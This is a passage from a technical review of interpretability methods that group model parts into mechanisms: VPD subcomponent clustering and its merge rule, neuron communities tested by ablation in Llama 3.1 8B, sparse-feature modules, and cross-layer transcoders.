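The first term in the brackets is the number of bits needed to name one of k groups, which is about 13.3 for 10,000 groups. In the second term, rᵢ is the group's rank, which is effectively the number of subcomponents in it. This term represents the length of the weights a person would have to examine to understand what the group does at that position, and α controls how much this term counts.

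Merging parts makes the names shorter and reduces the number of groups to name, but each use of a larger group brings in more weights. If α were 0, the best grouping would put the whole model in one group, while a very large α would merge only parts that are always important together.

Suppose two subcomponents are each important at s positions, and a share c of those positions is common to both. Kept apart, they cost

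2s (log₂k + α)

Once merged, the group is important wherever either member is. That happens at s(2 − c) positions, and the group has rank 2, so the cost is

s(2 − c)(log₂k + 2α)

Treating k and k − 1 as equal, merging lowers the cost when

α < [c / (1 − c)] × (log₂k) / 2

With 10,000 groups and α = 1, c has to be above about 0.13, so two equally frequent parts merge if they coincide on more than about 13 per cent of their uses.

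For example, suppose two parts are each important at 1,000 positions and together take about 28,600 bits when kept separate. If they share 600 of those positions, the merged group is important at 1,400 positions and takes about 21,400 bits, so they merge. If they share only 100, the merged group is important at 1,900 positions and takes about 29,000 bits, so they stay separate.

The published merge condition follows only if the merged group's count includes every position where at least one part is important. The appendix is confusing here because its formula for the change in cost gives the merged group a symbol already defined as the number of positions where both parts are important. Taken literally, the formula would favor merging parts that are never important at the same position, because the merged group's count would be zero.

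### What the merge rule gets wrong

The setting α works much like the resolution parameter in community detection. Two equally frequent parts must coincide on about 60 per cent of their uses before they merge at α = 10, but on only 1.5 per cent at α = 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully. The components they describe therefore reflect one of many possible levels of detail, and the method does not show that it is the right one.

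The 13 per cent figure is also too high because it leaves out the saving from every other group's name getting slightly shorter when two groups merge. This saves only about 0.00014 bits per use, but over all uses the total in bits is about 1.44 times the average group's count. Including this saving lowers the threshold at α = 1 from 13 per cent to about 4 per cent for two parts of average frequency.

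Merging two rare parts can lower the clustering objective even if they are never used together. At α = 1, this happens when each part is used less than about 0.72 times as often as the average. The average subcomponent in this model is important at about 2 per cent of positions, so the cutoff would be about 1.5 per cent. Raising α lowers the cutoff but doesn't remove it. A group of rare parts could therefore exist only because merging them shortens the list of groups.

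Very common subcomponents have the opposite problem, because the clustering objective doesn't correct for chance. If two unrelated subcomponents are each important at 20 per cent of positions, each will also be important at about 20 per cent of the positions where the other is, which is enough for them to merge at α = 1. The z-scores that Shilov and colleagues use for neurons would give such a pair an edge weight near zero.

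The rule deals sensibly with many parts that serve several mechanisms. Suppose a rare part is only ever important when a common one is. At α = 1, the rule merges them only if the common part is less than about 14 times as frequent, because otherwise the rare part's weights would be included in too many descriptions where they aren't needed. This keeps a moderately common routine in its own group, separate from the rare mechanisms that use it, although those mechanisms will then look incomplete.

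### How the algorithm searches

There are far too many possible groupings to check them all, so the algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. At each step, it ranks the possible merges by how much they lower the objective function and picks one at random, with the odds strongly favouring the highest-ranked. The top merge has about an 18 per cent chance of being picked, and the top five together have 63 per cent. Always picking the top merge could lead to a poor grouping, because an early merge can't be undone.

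The algorithm merges groups until only one is left, then returns the groups from the step at which further merges stopped lowering the cost. The number of groups doesn't have to be fixed in advance, which is an advantage over spectral clustering. But that number depends on α, and because the merges are random, two runs can give different groups.

### The angled-bracket component

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were usually interpretable. The clearest example of a group in use is in their study of how the model closes the bracket in "< u , v". The graph for this prediction contains one component that spans two layers, with one member in the attention value matrix of layer 1 and two in the value matrix of layer 2 (the four layers are numbered from 0). All three members are important mainly on opening angled brackets and close variants, and they appear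 to carry forward the information that an angled bracket has opened.

The algorithm did connect parts across layers here, and the connection makes sense. But the component covers only a small piece of the bracket mechanism, whose graph has 158 subcomponents. Two other subcomponents in layer 1's value matrix also seem to specialise in angled brackets, but the paper doesn't list them as members. The two MLP subcomponents that most raise the probability of a closing bracket are important at the later token, so they don't fit the component's pattern. The component is best described as a group of parts that respond to the same symbol.

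When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the graph's layer 2 attention output subcomponents at the token "v", the probability of the closing angled bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.02, while that of a closing round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279. This shows that layer 2 carries information about which kind of bracket is open. However, this tests a whole layer's contribution to the graph, and they don't report removing the component itself.

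Interactions between subcomponents inside the MLPs, where two of them can affect the same neuron, give some further evidence that the groups are meaningful. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the strength of these interactions and found that many of the strong ones fell within components. Most of the others came from a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. This evidence is partly circular, because the measure multiplies how much two subcomponents' weights overlap by how much their activity overlaps. Groups built from subcomponents that are important together would show some of this pattern even if their weights had nothing special in common.

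Comparing training runs gave less encouraging results. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent in one run with the most similar one in another, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. For whole components it was 0.32, a smaller increase than might be expected if the runs had found the same mechanisms and only split them differently. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, there may be no single correct set of groups.

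### Parts that act at different positions

Because the algorithm only counts coincidences at the same token position, it misses circuits like the toy induction head. Bushnaq and colleagues' own analysis of attention contains a way to find some of these missing connections. Attention compares a query from the later token with a key from the earlier one. If you replace the query and key matrices with their subcomponents, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

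score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_qᵀ R u_k)(v_k · y)

Here x and y are the activations at the later and earlier tokens. The outer factors measure how strongly each subcomponent responds to its own token. The middle factor measures how well the two subcomponents fit together. R is a fixed rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. Since the middle factor contains no activations, it can show that two subcomponents belong together even if they are never important at the same position.

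One query subcomponent in layer 1 is important on verbs such as "is" and "seems", usually when "it" or "there" comes before them. It fits strongly with one key subcomponent that responds to "it" and another that responds mostly to "there" and "here". Together, the three detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". Counting how often subcomponents coincide on the same token would give little reason to group the query with either key, because the query responds to the verb and the keys respond to the word before it.

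Coincidence can also suggest a connection for the wrong reason. Another query subcomponent in layer 1 is important at 96.7 per cent of positions, and a key subcomponent at 99.8 per cent. Their weights fit together most strongly at short distances, so they appear to direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention in every head that showed it, while removing other query subcomponents made no visible difference. These two probably do belong together, but the grouping algorithm would find that they coincide at nearly every position, as each does with any other part that is almost always on, including a key subcomponent in layer 3.

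A graph that combined these weight-based links with attributions between layers would contain much of the information that the current algorithm leaves out. Researchers would still have to decide how much a strong fit between weights should count relative to frequent joint use, and the description length does not determine that balance.

### Grouping after training

VPD groups subcomponents into components only after training the subcomponents, which makes training stricter than necessary. When two unimportant subcomponents are separate, the output must be preserved even if the adversary removes either one alone. Treating them as a single component would only require the output to be preserved when both shrink together.

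When two subcomponents cancel each other out, VPD has to mark both as important. If they were really two halves of one mechanism, removing only one half would be an artificial test, and the whole mechanism might not be needed on that input. VPD would then report more important subcomponents than necessary, and the grouping algorithm would count them as used on inputs where they weren't needed. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes much trouble in practice. They suggest that later methods could group the subcomponents during training and use the groups to decide which masks to test.

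Another option is to choose the behaviour before decomposing the model. Vigouroux and Sharkey propose a method for this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. It looks only for the parts that process a chosen set of inputs and puts everything else in one large component. They report that it recovers reproducible circuits in language models, and they used it to extract a submodel that only handles CSS, the code that styles web pages. This approach avoids sorting through 10,000 parts and needs less computing power. But it can only recover mechanisms for inputs that somebody thought to choose, and the parts it finds for a broad task such as CSS may still belong to several mechanisms.

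### Coactivation against other measures

After the toy-network tests, Mayner used the VPD decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model to compare coactivation with tangent-field and K-FAC, two of the measures that account for effects on the output.

The original plan was to build the clusters on one set of documents and test them on another, but this was impossible because the training text was already shuffled and had no labels identifying each sequence's document. Before calculating any test results, Mayner amended the protocol to split 977 text sequences instead. Passages from the same document could still end up on both sides of the split.

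Mayner chose the number of clusters using 195 validation sequences, without using the 196 test sequences. Of the numbers tried, 1,024 clusters gave the best average score over the three methods, with about ten live subcomponents per cluster.

The main test measured compression by keeping some clusters, removing the others, and recording the KL divergence from the unmodified model's next-token predictions. Repeating this for different amounts of total rank gives a curve, and a smaller area under the curve means that the clusters preserve the predictions better for their size. Four runs and 196 test sequences gave 784 comparisons.

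Coactivation clearly did best. The area was larger by 0.0129 for tangent-field (adjusted interval 0.0121 to 0.0139) and by 0.0109 for K-FAC (0.0101 to 0.0117). These differences are large compared with the average area over all three methods on the validation sequences, which was only 0.0080. If the gaps were similar on those sequences, coactivation's own area must have been close to zero there, so its clusters reproduced the model's predictions almost perfectly over the range tested.

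Mayner also tested clusters on two specific behaviours, closing brackets and choosing possessive pronouns such as "her". Necessity was the drop in the correct token's log-probability after removing the clusters selected for the behaviour. Recovery was the share of the log-probability that came back when only those clusters were switched on, where 1 means full recovery. Three of the test prompts show the pattern:

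| Prompt and correct next token | Result | Coactivation | Tangent-field | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" → "her" | Necessity | 14.24 | 1.66 | 1.78 |
| | Recovery | 0.999 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| "The prose insertion is (the internal identifier" → ")" | Necessity | 18.26 | 4.67 | 5.69 |
| | Recovery | 0.994 | 0.883 | 0.916 |
| "The prose insertion is [a deterministic ordering" → "]" | Necessity | 9.33 | 2.97 | 2.21 |
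| | Recovery | 0.998 | 0.804 | 0.850 |

Over all the prompts, coactivation scored 7 to 8.5 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher on necessity than either tangent-field or K-FAC for both behaviours. On the pronoun prompts, it also recovered 0.96 more of the gap than tangent-field and 0.85 more than K-FAC. Each run had only 16 pronoun prompts, compared with 60 for brackets, but all the intervals for necessity and recovery favoured coactivation.

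Coactivation had worse off-target effects, meaning that removing its selected clusters changed unrelated predictions more. On the bracket prompts, the KL divergence for unrelated text was 6.18 lower with tangent-field clusters. Mayner's preregistered rule still favoured coactivation for both behaviours, because the tangent-field clusters' worse results on necessity and recovery outweighed this advantage.

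### Whether these tests favour coactivation

The compression test probably favours coactivation to some extent. To reproduce the original model's predictions on a text, the masked model needs all the subcomponents that are causally important there. Clustering by coactivation groups subcomponents that are important on the same inputs, so a few clusters can cover most of the ones needed. Clustering by similar effects may spread those subcomponents over many groups, each of which also includes subcomponents that are unnecessary for that text.

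The result still shows that coactivation clusters describe usage patterns that extend to other text, since the test sequences were new and the KL divergence came from removing parts of the model. But a cluster could do well on this test while containing two mechanisms that merely tend to occur together. For example, grouping the parts that close brackets with the parts that predict Greek letters would be efficient for mathematical text.

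The controls also suggest that compression measures something other than mechanism recovery. Identity-G, a control that ignores the direction of a subcomponent's effects, came second, only 0.0070 behind coactivation and ahead of both tangent-field and K-FAC. On the toy networks with known mechanisms, identity-G had done no better than chance, while K-FAC had recovered some of the correct groups and done well on the VPD decompositions. K-FAC may simply work badly on real language models, but identity-G's second place would still be surprising if compression were a good stand-in for finding mechanisms.

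The necessity results are hard to interpret for a different reason. Removing the clusters lowered the closing bracket's log-probability by 18.26. Since a log-probability can't be above 0, the bracket ended up at −18.26 or lower, whereas choosing at random from the model's 50,277 tokens would give it about −10.8. Removing the clusters must therefore have done more than delete the information that a bracket was open. It probably disrupted the model more generally, which would also explain the large off-target effects.

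Coactivation may therefore score higher on necessity partly because some of its clusters contain parts that the model uses widely. Comparing the removal of each cluster with the removal of random clusters of the same size and frequency, as Li and Subramani did for attention heads and MLP blocks, would help separate general damage from damage to the chosen behaviour.

Recovery is stronger evidence, because general disruption can't explain why the selected clusters alone produce the right answer. The tangent-field and K-FAC clusters clearly missed something essential for pronouns. Even so, the six subcomponents that predicted "her" in the princess sentence passed the same kind of test and then failed an adversarial one.

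Mayner had planned another test that might have more directly addressed whether parts in a cluster work together. It would have compared interactions between matched pairs of parts, and needed 256 exact matches in each condition. The coactivation clusters produced no exact matches in any of the four runs, so Mayner could not run the test. Mayner recommends keeping coactivation for this model and protocol, but does not claim that it is better in general.

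## Groups of neurons and features tested by removing them

The language model that VPD split into subcomponents has 67 million parameters. Neurons don't require decomposition, so researchers can look for groups of them in much larger models and then remove each group to see what it does. Shilov and colleagues did this in November 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the model used with VPD. They recorded which neurons mattered most on each of ten million prompts and looked for sets that repeatedly appeared together.

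### Why neurons are worth grouping

Neurons were thought to make poor circuit components, and a test on the small model Pythia-70M seemed to confirm this. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ranked the model's parts by their estimated effect on choosing a singular or plural verb. They kept the highest-ranked parts, set the rest to their average values, and measured how much of the model's performance survived. With sparse autoencoder features, fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of it, while it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because some nodes in the feature circuits are error terms, which hold whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

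Arora and colleagues traced the gap to two choices. Earlier comparisons had counted the coordinates of an MLP's output vector as neurons. No non-linear function acts on those coordinates one at a time, so nothing leads the model to use each one for a separate purpose. Using the entries of the expanded vector inside the MLP instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap came from the usual attribution method, integrated gradients, which averages gradients at several points between two inputs and is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats each non-linear function as a fixed multiplier and needs only one backward pass.

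Arora and colleagues also tested groups they had assembled by hand. When Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", 257 neurons have high attributions. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The "Texas" group has one neuron in layer 6 and one in layer 21, and the "say a capital" group has four neurons in layers 17 to 23. They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The "state" group left the top answer unchanged.

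So a few neurons in widely separated layers can control one step of a calculation. But this case study doesn't compare the groups with random groups of the same size, and it leaves 234 of the 257 neurons unsorted. Sorting by hand also doesn't scale, and Arora and colleagues called for a principled way to cluster neurons. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), supplies one. It uses spectral clustering to group neurons that respond to similar input tokens and push the output in similar directions. Somebody still has to choose the task first.

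### Finding neurons that recur together

Shilov and colleagues started from ordinary text instead of a task. Half of their prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text. They added about 470,000 prompts aimed at particular behaviours, such as writing code or switching language. On each prompt they scored every MLP neuron at the last token by

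a = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ)/∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the token the model thinks most likely to come next. The product estimates how much that token's log-probability would change if the neuron's activation fell to zero. A neuron gets a low score if it is inactive, and also if it is very active but the prediction doesn't depend on it.

One check on the score used a known addition mechanism. Feucht and colleagues had earlier identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that add numbers and also help with questions about hours, months and weekdays. On plain addition, 17 of the 28 were among the 40 highest-scoring of the layer's 14,336 neurons. On weekday questions, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 known neurons. This is good evidence for the ranking, but it doesn't test the grouping.

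Shilov and colleagues kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers on every prompt, or 150 of the 430,080 neurons in those layers. They left out the last two layers, where influence is spread over too many neurons. The quota of five applies even to layers that hardly affect the prediction, so some of the 150 were kept only to fill it. They connected two neurons with an edge if the pair appeared together on at least five prompts and had a z-score, which measures how far that count exceeds chance, of at least 8.

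The Leiden algorithm then partitioned the graph under the Constant Potts Model at six resolutions, with γ set to 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. The values are this high because γ is a threshold on z-scores here, not on a density between 0 and 1, and z-scores over ten million prompts can be very large. If two neurons each make the list on 10,000 prompts, they would coincide by chance on about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If they coincide on 1,000, the z-score is about 313, even though each appears without the other on 90 per cent of its prompts.

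With the usual formula for a z-score, two rare neurons that always appeared together would score about 3,160, the square root of ten million. For equally frequent rare neurons, a γ of 32 therefore corresponds to appearing together in about 1 per cent of their uses, 256 to about 8 per cent, and 1,024 to about 32 per cent. If the graph were built from one million prompts, the same pattern of use would give z-scores about a third as large, so a γ of 256 would require a much closer association.

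After partitioning, Shilov and colleagues removed 17 "always on" neurons, which had appeared on the list for more than 20 per cent of prompts. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons and pooled the results from all six resolutions.

### Three ablation tests

To test a community on a new prompt, they chose a set S of layers that contain some of its neurons. They then ran the model three more times, each time setting some activations in those layers to zero at the last token:

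- For community necessity, they removed the community's neurons in S and left everything else alone. The KL divergence from the original prediction had to be at least 0.7.
- For sufficiency, they kept the community and the always-on neurons and removed every other MLP neuron in S. The divergence had to be at most 0.2.
- For layer necessity, they removed every MLP neuron in S except the always-on ones. The divergence had to be at least 0.7.

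If the intact model is certain of one token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability has fallen to about 0.5, while 0.2 means that it is still about 0.82. Layer necessity matters because if the model can do without a layer, any group in that layer, even an empty one, counts as sufficient to replace it.

A community explains a prompt if it passes all three tests for the same S. The attention heads, the other layers and all earlier token positions keep working normally during the tests, so a community that passes for one layer explains only what that layer's MLP adds at the last token.

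### How much the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues ran these tests on about 8.9 million held-out prompts. Some community explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of them, at least four layers on 8.7 per cent, and at least twelve on 3.3 per cent. Most of the explained prompts therefore have a community that works across several layers. Communities with at most 16 neurons account for much of this total, explaining at least one layer on 6.7 per cent of prompts.

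Because thousands of communities were each tried on many sets of layers, some could pass the tests by luck. To estimate how often this happens, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. Each community kept its size and layers, and each neuron appeared as often as before. In a comparison at the scale of one million prompts, the real communities explained 9.94 per cent of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91 per cent. This is a far better control than choosing neurons at random, because the shuffled communities contain the same influential neurons in the wrong combinations. The result implies that more than a quarter of the one-layer coverage doesn't depend on correct grouping, probably because one strong neuron is sometimes enough for a whole community to pass.

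The published comparison with shuffled communities covers only the one-layer measure. Testing shuffled communities at four or twelve layers would be a more useful control for cross-layer mechanisms. They would presumably do worse than at one layer, since the prediction would have to survive the removal of many more neurons.

Coverage depended heavily on the scoring method. It fell to 6.31 per cent with the gradient alone, and was between 2.53 and 2.74 per cent with three scores that used only activations, slightly below the shuffled communities. The shuffled communities contained neurons that the better score had selected, which gave them an advantage, so activation-based groups aren't necessarily random. Still, the result suggests that clustering neurons by which ones fire together is a poor way to find groups that affect the output. This is consistent with the success of coactivation in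 the VPD model, because causal importance measures whether the model needs a part as well as whether the part is active.

The six resolutions together covered 10.3 per cent of prompts. The best single resolution, γ = 256, covered 5.7 per cent, and the best pair, 128 and 512, covered 8.1 per cent. Adding eight more resolutions, most of them lower, raised coverage by only 0.09 percentage points. Even the best single resolution misses almost half of the prompts explained by all six, which is what you'd expect if mechanisms differ widely in how tightly their neurons are associated.

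### The six neurons behind "an"

One community makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. It has six neurons between layers 2 and 14, each in a different layer. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model gives "essential" a probability of 0.75. Removing the six neurons changes its top choice to "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested these neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They chose the prompts without regard to whether the community had passed its tests on them, which matters because testing a community only where it has already passed would guarantee success. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Random neurons are a weak control, since most neurons do little on any given prompt. The sufficiency result is more impressive, because keeping only the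 community and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

Removing every MLP neuron in those layers except the always-on ones gave a median of 3.15, lower than the median from removing only the six. One possible reason is that other neurons in those layers promote words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

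To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community passes and kept every possible subset of its members. Each time, they removed all the other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones. The table labels each neuron by its layer number.

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
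| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect by itself, yet removing it from the full set makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and several combinations of them are enough to produce it. Anyone who tested these neurons one at a time would conclude that the model needs none of them. Testing every combination of six neurons in a model with more than 400,000 is impossible, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to remove together. This is probably the best argument in this line of work for clustering neurons before ablating them.

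The same table shows that the layer counts can be misleading. The "an" community counts as explaining six layers, but two neurons in two of those layers do nearly as well, with every MLP neuron in the other four removed except the always-on ones. Likewise, a community that passes the test for twelve layers may include several layers that act only as backups or do nothing on that prompt.

Voting also differs from a mechanism with successive steps, such as parts A, B and C of the bracket example. The "an" neurons can all read the same token and push in the same direction. By contrast, in a community that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Shilov and colleagues expect some communities to contain sequences of steps, but they removed groups without tracing what passes between the members, so they can't tell a sequence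 from a vote.

### Mostly phrases and formatting

Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the 5,281 communities at γ = 256 that explained at least ten held-out prompts. They gave it up to 100 prompts for each community, with the predictions before and after ablation.

| Behaviour | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing or promoting particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
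| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing part of a word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |

A typical phrase community promotes "each" when "each other" is coming. Another community, with two neurons in layer 29, stops the model from producing "fraction" too often. There are few grammar communities, but each applies to a lot of text. Communities for retrieval and computation, where an explanation would be most interesting, are rare. Communities at this resolution explain 5.7 per cent of prompts, so those for retrieval and computation account for at most about 0.17 per cent of all held-out prompts. The labels are rough, and Shilov and colleagues warn that some may be wrong or too broad.

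The computations they did find include addition, done by a community with eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, and multiplication and division, both done by a 42-neuron community. Removing the 42-neuron community changes the model's answer to "799 = 17 x" from 47 to 43. The addition community can contain at most eight of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified in layer 18, so it is either a core or a fragment of the known mechanism.

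The method's restriction to the last token probably explains some of the shortage. When the model continues "2+5=", neurons at earlier positions may process the two numbers before others add them at the last position, but the graph contains only the neurons that act at the last position. Similarly, a community of 32 neurons in layers 0 to 8 that closes parentheses can't include whatever marked the opening parenthesis at an earlier token.

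The graph also misses behaviours that hardly ever occur in the ten million prompts, and Shilov and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to the text they used. They suggest that models may have small groups of neurons dedicated to common tasks that need exact answers, such as agreement and punctuation. This is plausible, but the method would find more of these tasks even if it weren't true, because they are common. Because the method misses rare behaviours, 10.3 per cent isn't an upper limit on what small groups of neurons can explain.

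### Grouping texts instead of parts

Leiden puts each neuron in only one community, so it handles neurons shared by several mechanisms poorly. Marks and colleagues avoid this problem by clustering places in text instead of neurons. Their unsupervised pipeline starts with places where Pythia-70M confidently predicts the right next token. It represents each place by a vector of activations, estimated feature effects, or gradients with respect to the model's weights. It then groups about 8,000 places by the similarity of their vectors using spectral clustering, except for weight gradients, where it uses k-means on 100,000 places. Each cluster's circuit consists of the features that most affect the model's predictions across that cluster.

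The same feature often appears in more than one circuit. Marks and colleagues traced circuits for subject-verb agreement from hand-written sentences. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("the athlete that the managers like does") and the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("the secretaries near the cars have") shared more than 85 per cent of their features. A method that assigned each feature to only one group would have to merge the two circuits or divide their shared features arbitrarily.

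The disadvantage is that the model may use different mechanisms on similar texts. One cluster contains places where the model predicts "to" before a verb. Its circuit has two routes, one for words that take "to" directly, as in "excited to", and one for objects that come between the word and "to", as in "asked us to". Another cluster, for continuing numbered lists, combines general features that count upwards with narrow ones that recognise a particular repeated pattern. Marks and colleagues found these mixtures by inspecting the circuits. Clustering the features within each circuit might separate the routes automatically.

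The pipeline produced thousands of circuits, but there is little evidence about how good they are. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero, and the study doesn't remove whole circuits or compare them with circuits for random sets of texts. Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of these clusters and circuits an open problem.

They do give strong ablation evidence for a group of features that a person selected. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. Its circuit had 67 features, and a human judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. Removing those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy at identifying the profession on balanced data from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. Its accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, where guessing would give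 50. Removing 55 features chosen using the balanced data gave the same accuracy on profession, while removing 55 neurons chosen the same way gave only 75.5 per cent. Removing a well-chosen group of features can therefore have a precise effect.

### Swapping one group for another

Ablating a group shows what stops working without it. A more demanding test is to replace one group with another and predict the new answer. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They connected two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the tokens of one prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They dropped features active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, and treated each connected piece of the remaining graph as a module.

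This needs no clustering algorithm and only a handful of prompts. But two features can easily correlate within a single prompt. If each is active on only one token, and it is the same token, their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly either responds. An edge may therefore show little more than that both features respond to the word *China*. The autoencoders also read the residual stream, where one layer's output remains available to later layers unless something removes it. The China module runs through nearly all the layers, and it may partly be one representation that each layer's dictionary detects again.

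The interventions are more convincing. Asked for the capital of China, the model normally answers "Beijing". When Deng and colleagues switched off the China module and amplified the Nigeria module, it answered "Abuja". When they replaced the module for capitals with the one for languages, it answered "Chinese", and when they made both changes, "English". They ran the same kind of test on translating words and transforming verbs, for example into the past tense. These are the average success rates:

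| Task and intervention | New country or word | New question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, whole modules | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Countries, strongest single feature | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translation, whole modules | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs, whole modules | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The single-feature baseline shows that grouping helps, but also that one feature produces most of the effect. It doesn't show that correlation identified the right features to group with it, because intervening on a module changes more features than the baseline does. A fairer comparison would use the same number of individually strong features from outside the module.

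The results also vary a lot between tasks. Removing country modules left accuracy on other country questions at 100 per cent. Removing verb modules cut accuracy on all three tasks to between 63 and 73 per cent, so those modules aren't specific to verbs. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* is a version of the study limited to country questions, so it covers the method's best case.

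The selection of modules wasn't fully automatic either. Each prompt produced several modules, and Deng and colleagues chose which ones stood for a country or a question partly by removing them and looking at what changed. For translation and verbs, they combined several modules because single ones didn't work. They couldn't have relied on the features' written descriptions, since no feature in the modules for Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. They think a simple rule could replace the manual step, but they haven't tested it.

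### When the parts are whole weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, worked with much larger parts. Their modules are structural units such as the query matrix of one attention layer. They studied three Llama-family models with about seven billion parameters each. They asked ChatGPT which cognitive skills the questions in 174 multiple-choice datasets required, then pruned each model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each module remained. They combined the skill labels with the pruning results to give each module a skill profile. They then connected modules with similar profiles and used Louvain to find communities.

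They also grouped the skills by the modules they share, and compared these groups with categories from cognitive science such as memory, executive function and language. The two did not clearly match at any level of pruning, as measured by the adjusted Rand index. As with the karate club, this could mean that the categories are irrelevant to the network, not that the communities are wrong. The communities of modules differed significantly in their skills, but this is weak evidence of specialisation because the modules were connected by similarity in skills.

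Bhandari and colleagues tested the communities by fine-tuning. For each set of skills, they trained the matching community alone, an equal-sized random set of modules, or the whole model. Training the community changed the weights most but gave no clear gain in accuracy over training the random set. Training the whole model worked best.

The random sets make this a controlled test, and the communities fail it. However, fine-tuning shows where a model can learn something new, which may not be where it already performs the task. The parts being clustered, whole weight matrices, are also very coarse. In the much smaller model that VPD decomposed, an average weight matrix had about 400 live subcomponents, so grouping whole matrices would have combined hundreds of different computations before the clustering began.

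## Cross-layer transcoders and the grouping of attribution graphs

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduces the work of grouping single-layer components. Each of its features reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one. If a model repeats a computation in six layers, one feature can represent all six near-copies, which would otherwise have to be found and grouped.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They still had to group features by hand to explain how the models answered a single prompt. Other researchers have since automated this grouping, and some have questioned whether features that write to many layers accurately describe what the model does.

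### One feature in place of a chain

Like a per-layer transcoder, a CLT learns to predict each MLP's output from a small number of active features. The features of layer i have activations

a⁽ⁱ⁾ = JumpReLU(E⁽ⁱ⁾x⁽ⁱ⁾)

where x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream at layer i, E⁽ⁱ⁾ is an encoder matrix, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The predicted output of layer j's MLP is

ŷ⁽ʲ⁾ = D₁ⱼa⁽¹⁾ + D₂ⱼa⁽²⁾ + … + Dⱼⱼa⁽ʲ⁾

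where the decoder matrix Dᵢⱼ determines what the features of layer i add to the output of layer j. A per-layer transcoder has only the last term. Training reduces the squared error between the predicted and real MLP outputs, summed over all layers, together with a penalty on active features. For a feature with activation a, the penalty is proportional to

tanh(c‖d‖a)

where c is a constant and ‖d‖ is the length of the vector you get by joining all the feature's decoder vectors end to end.

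Suppose the MLPs in layers 1, 2 and 3 all respond to the word "Copenhagen" by adding the same direction to the residual stream, in amounts of 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Per-layer transcoders need one feature for each layer. Each later feature also reads what the earlier ones wrote, so a graph of their influence has three nodes and three arrows. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single layer 1 feature with three decoder vectors of lengths 1, 0.6 and 0.4, so the three nodes become one and the arrows between them disappear.

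Ameisen and colleagues found a longer chain of this kind on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, the graph had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT replaced with features in layer 1. In an example they use to compare the two methods, the average path from input to output had a length of 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But the CLT needs many more parameters, because each feature has a decoder vector for every layer it can write to. The research model has 17 layers with MLPs, so its CLT needs 153 decoder matrices instead of 17.

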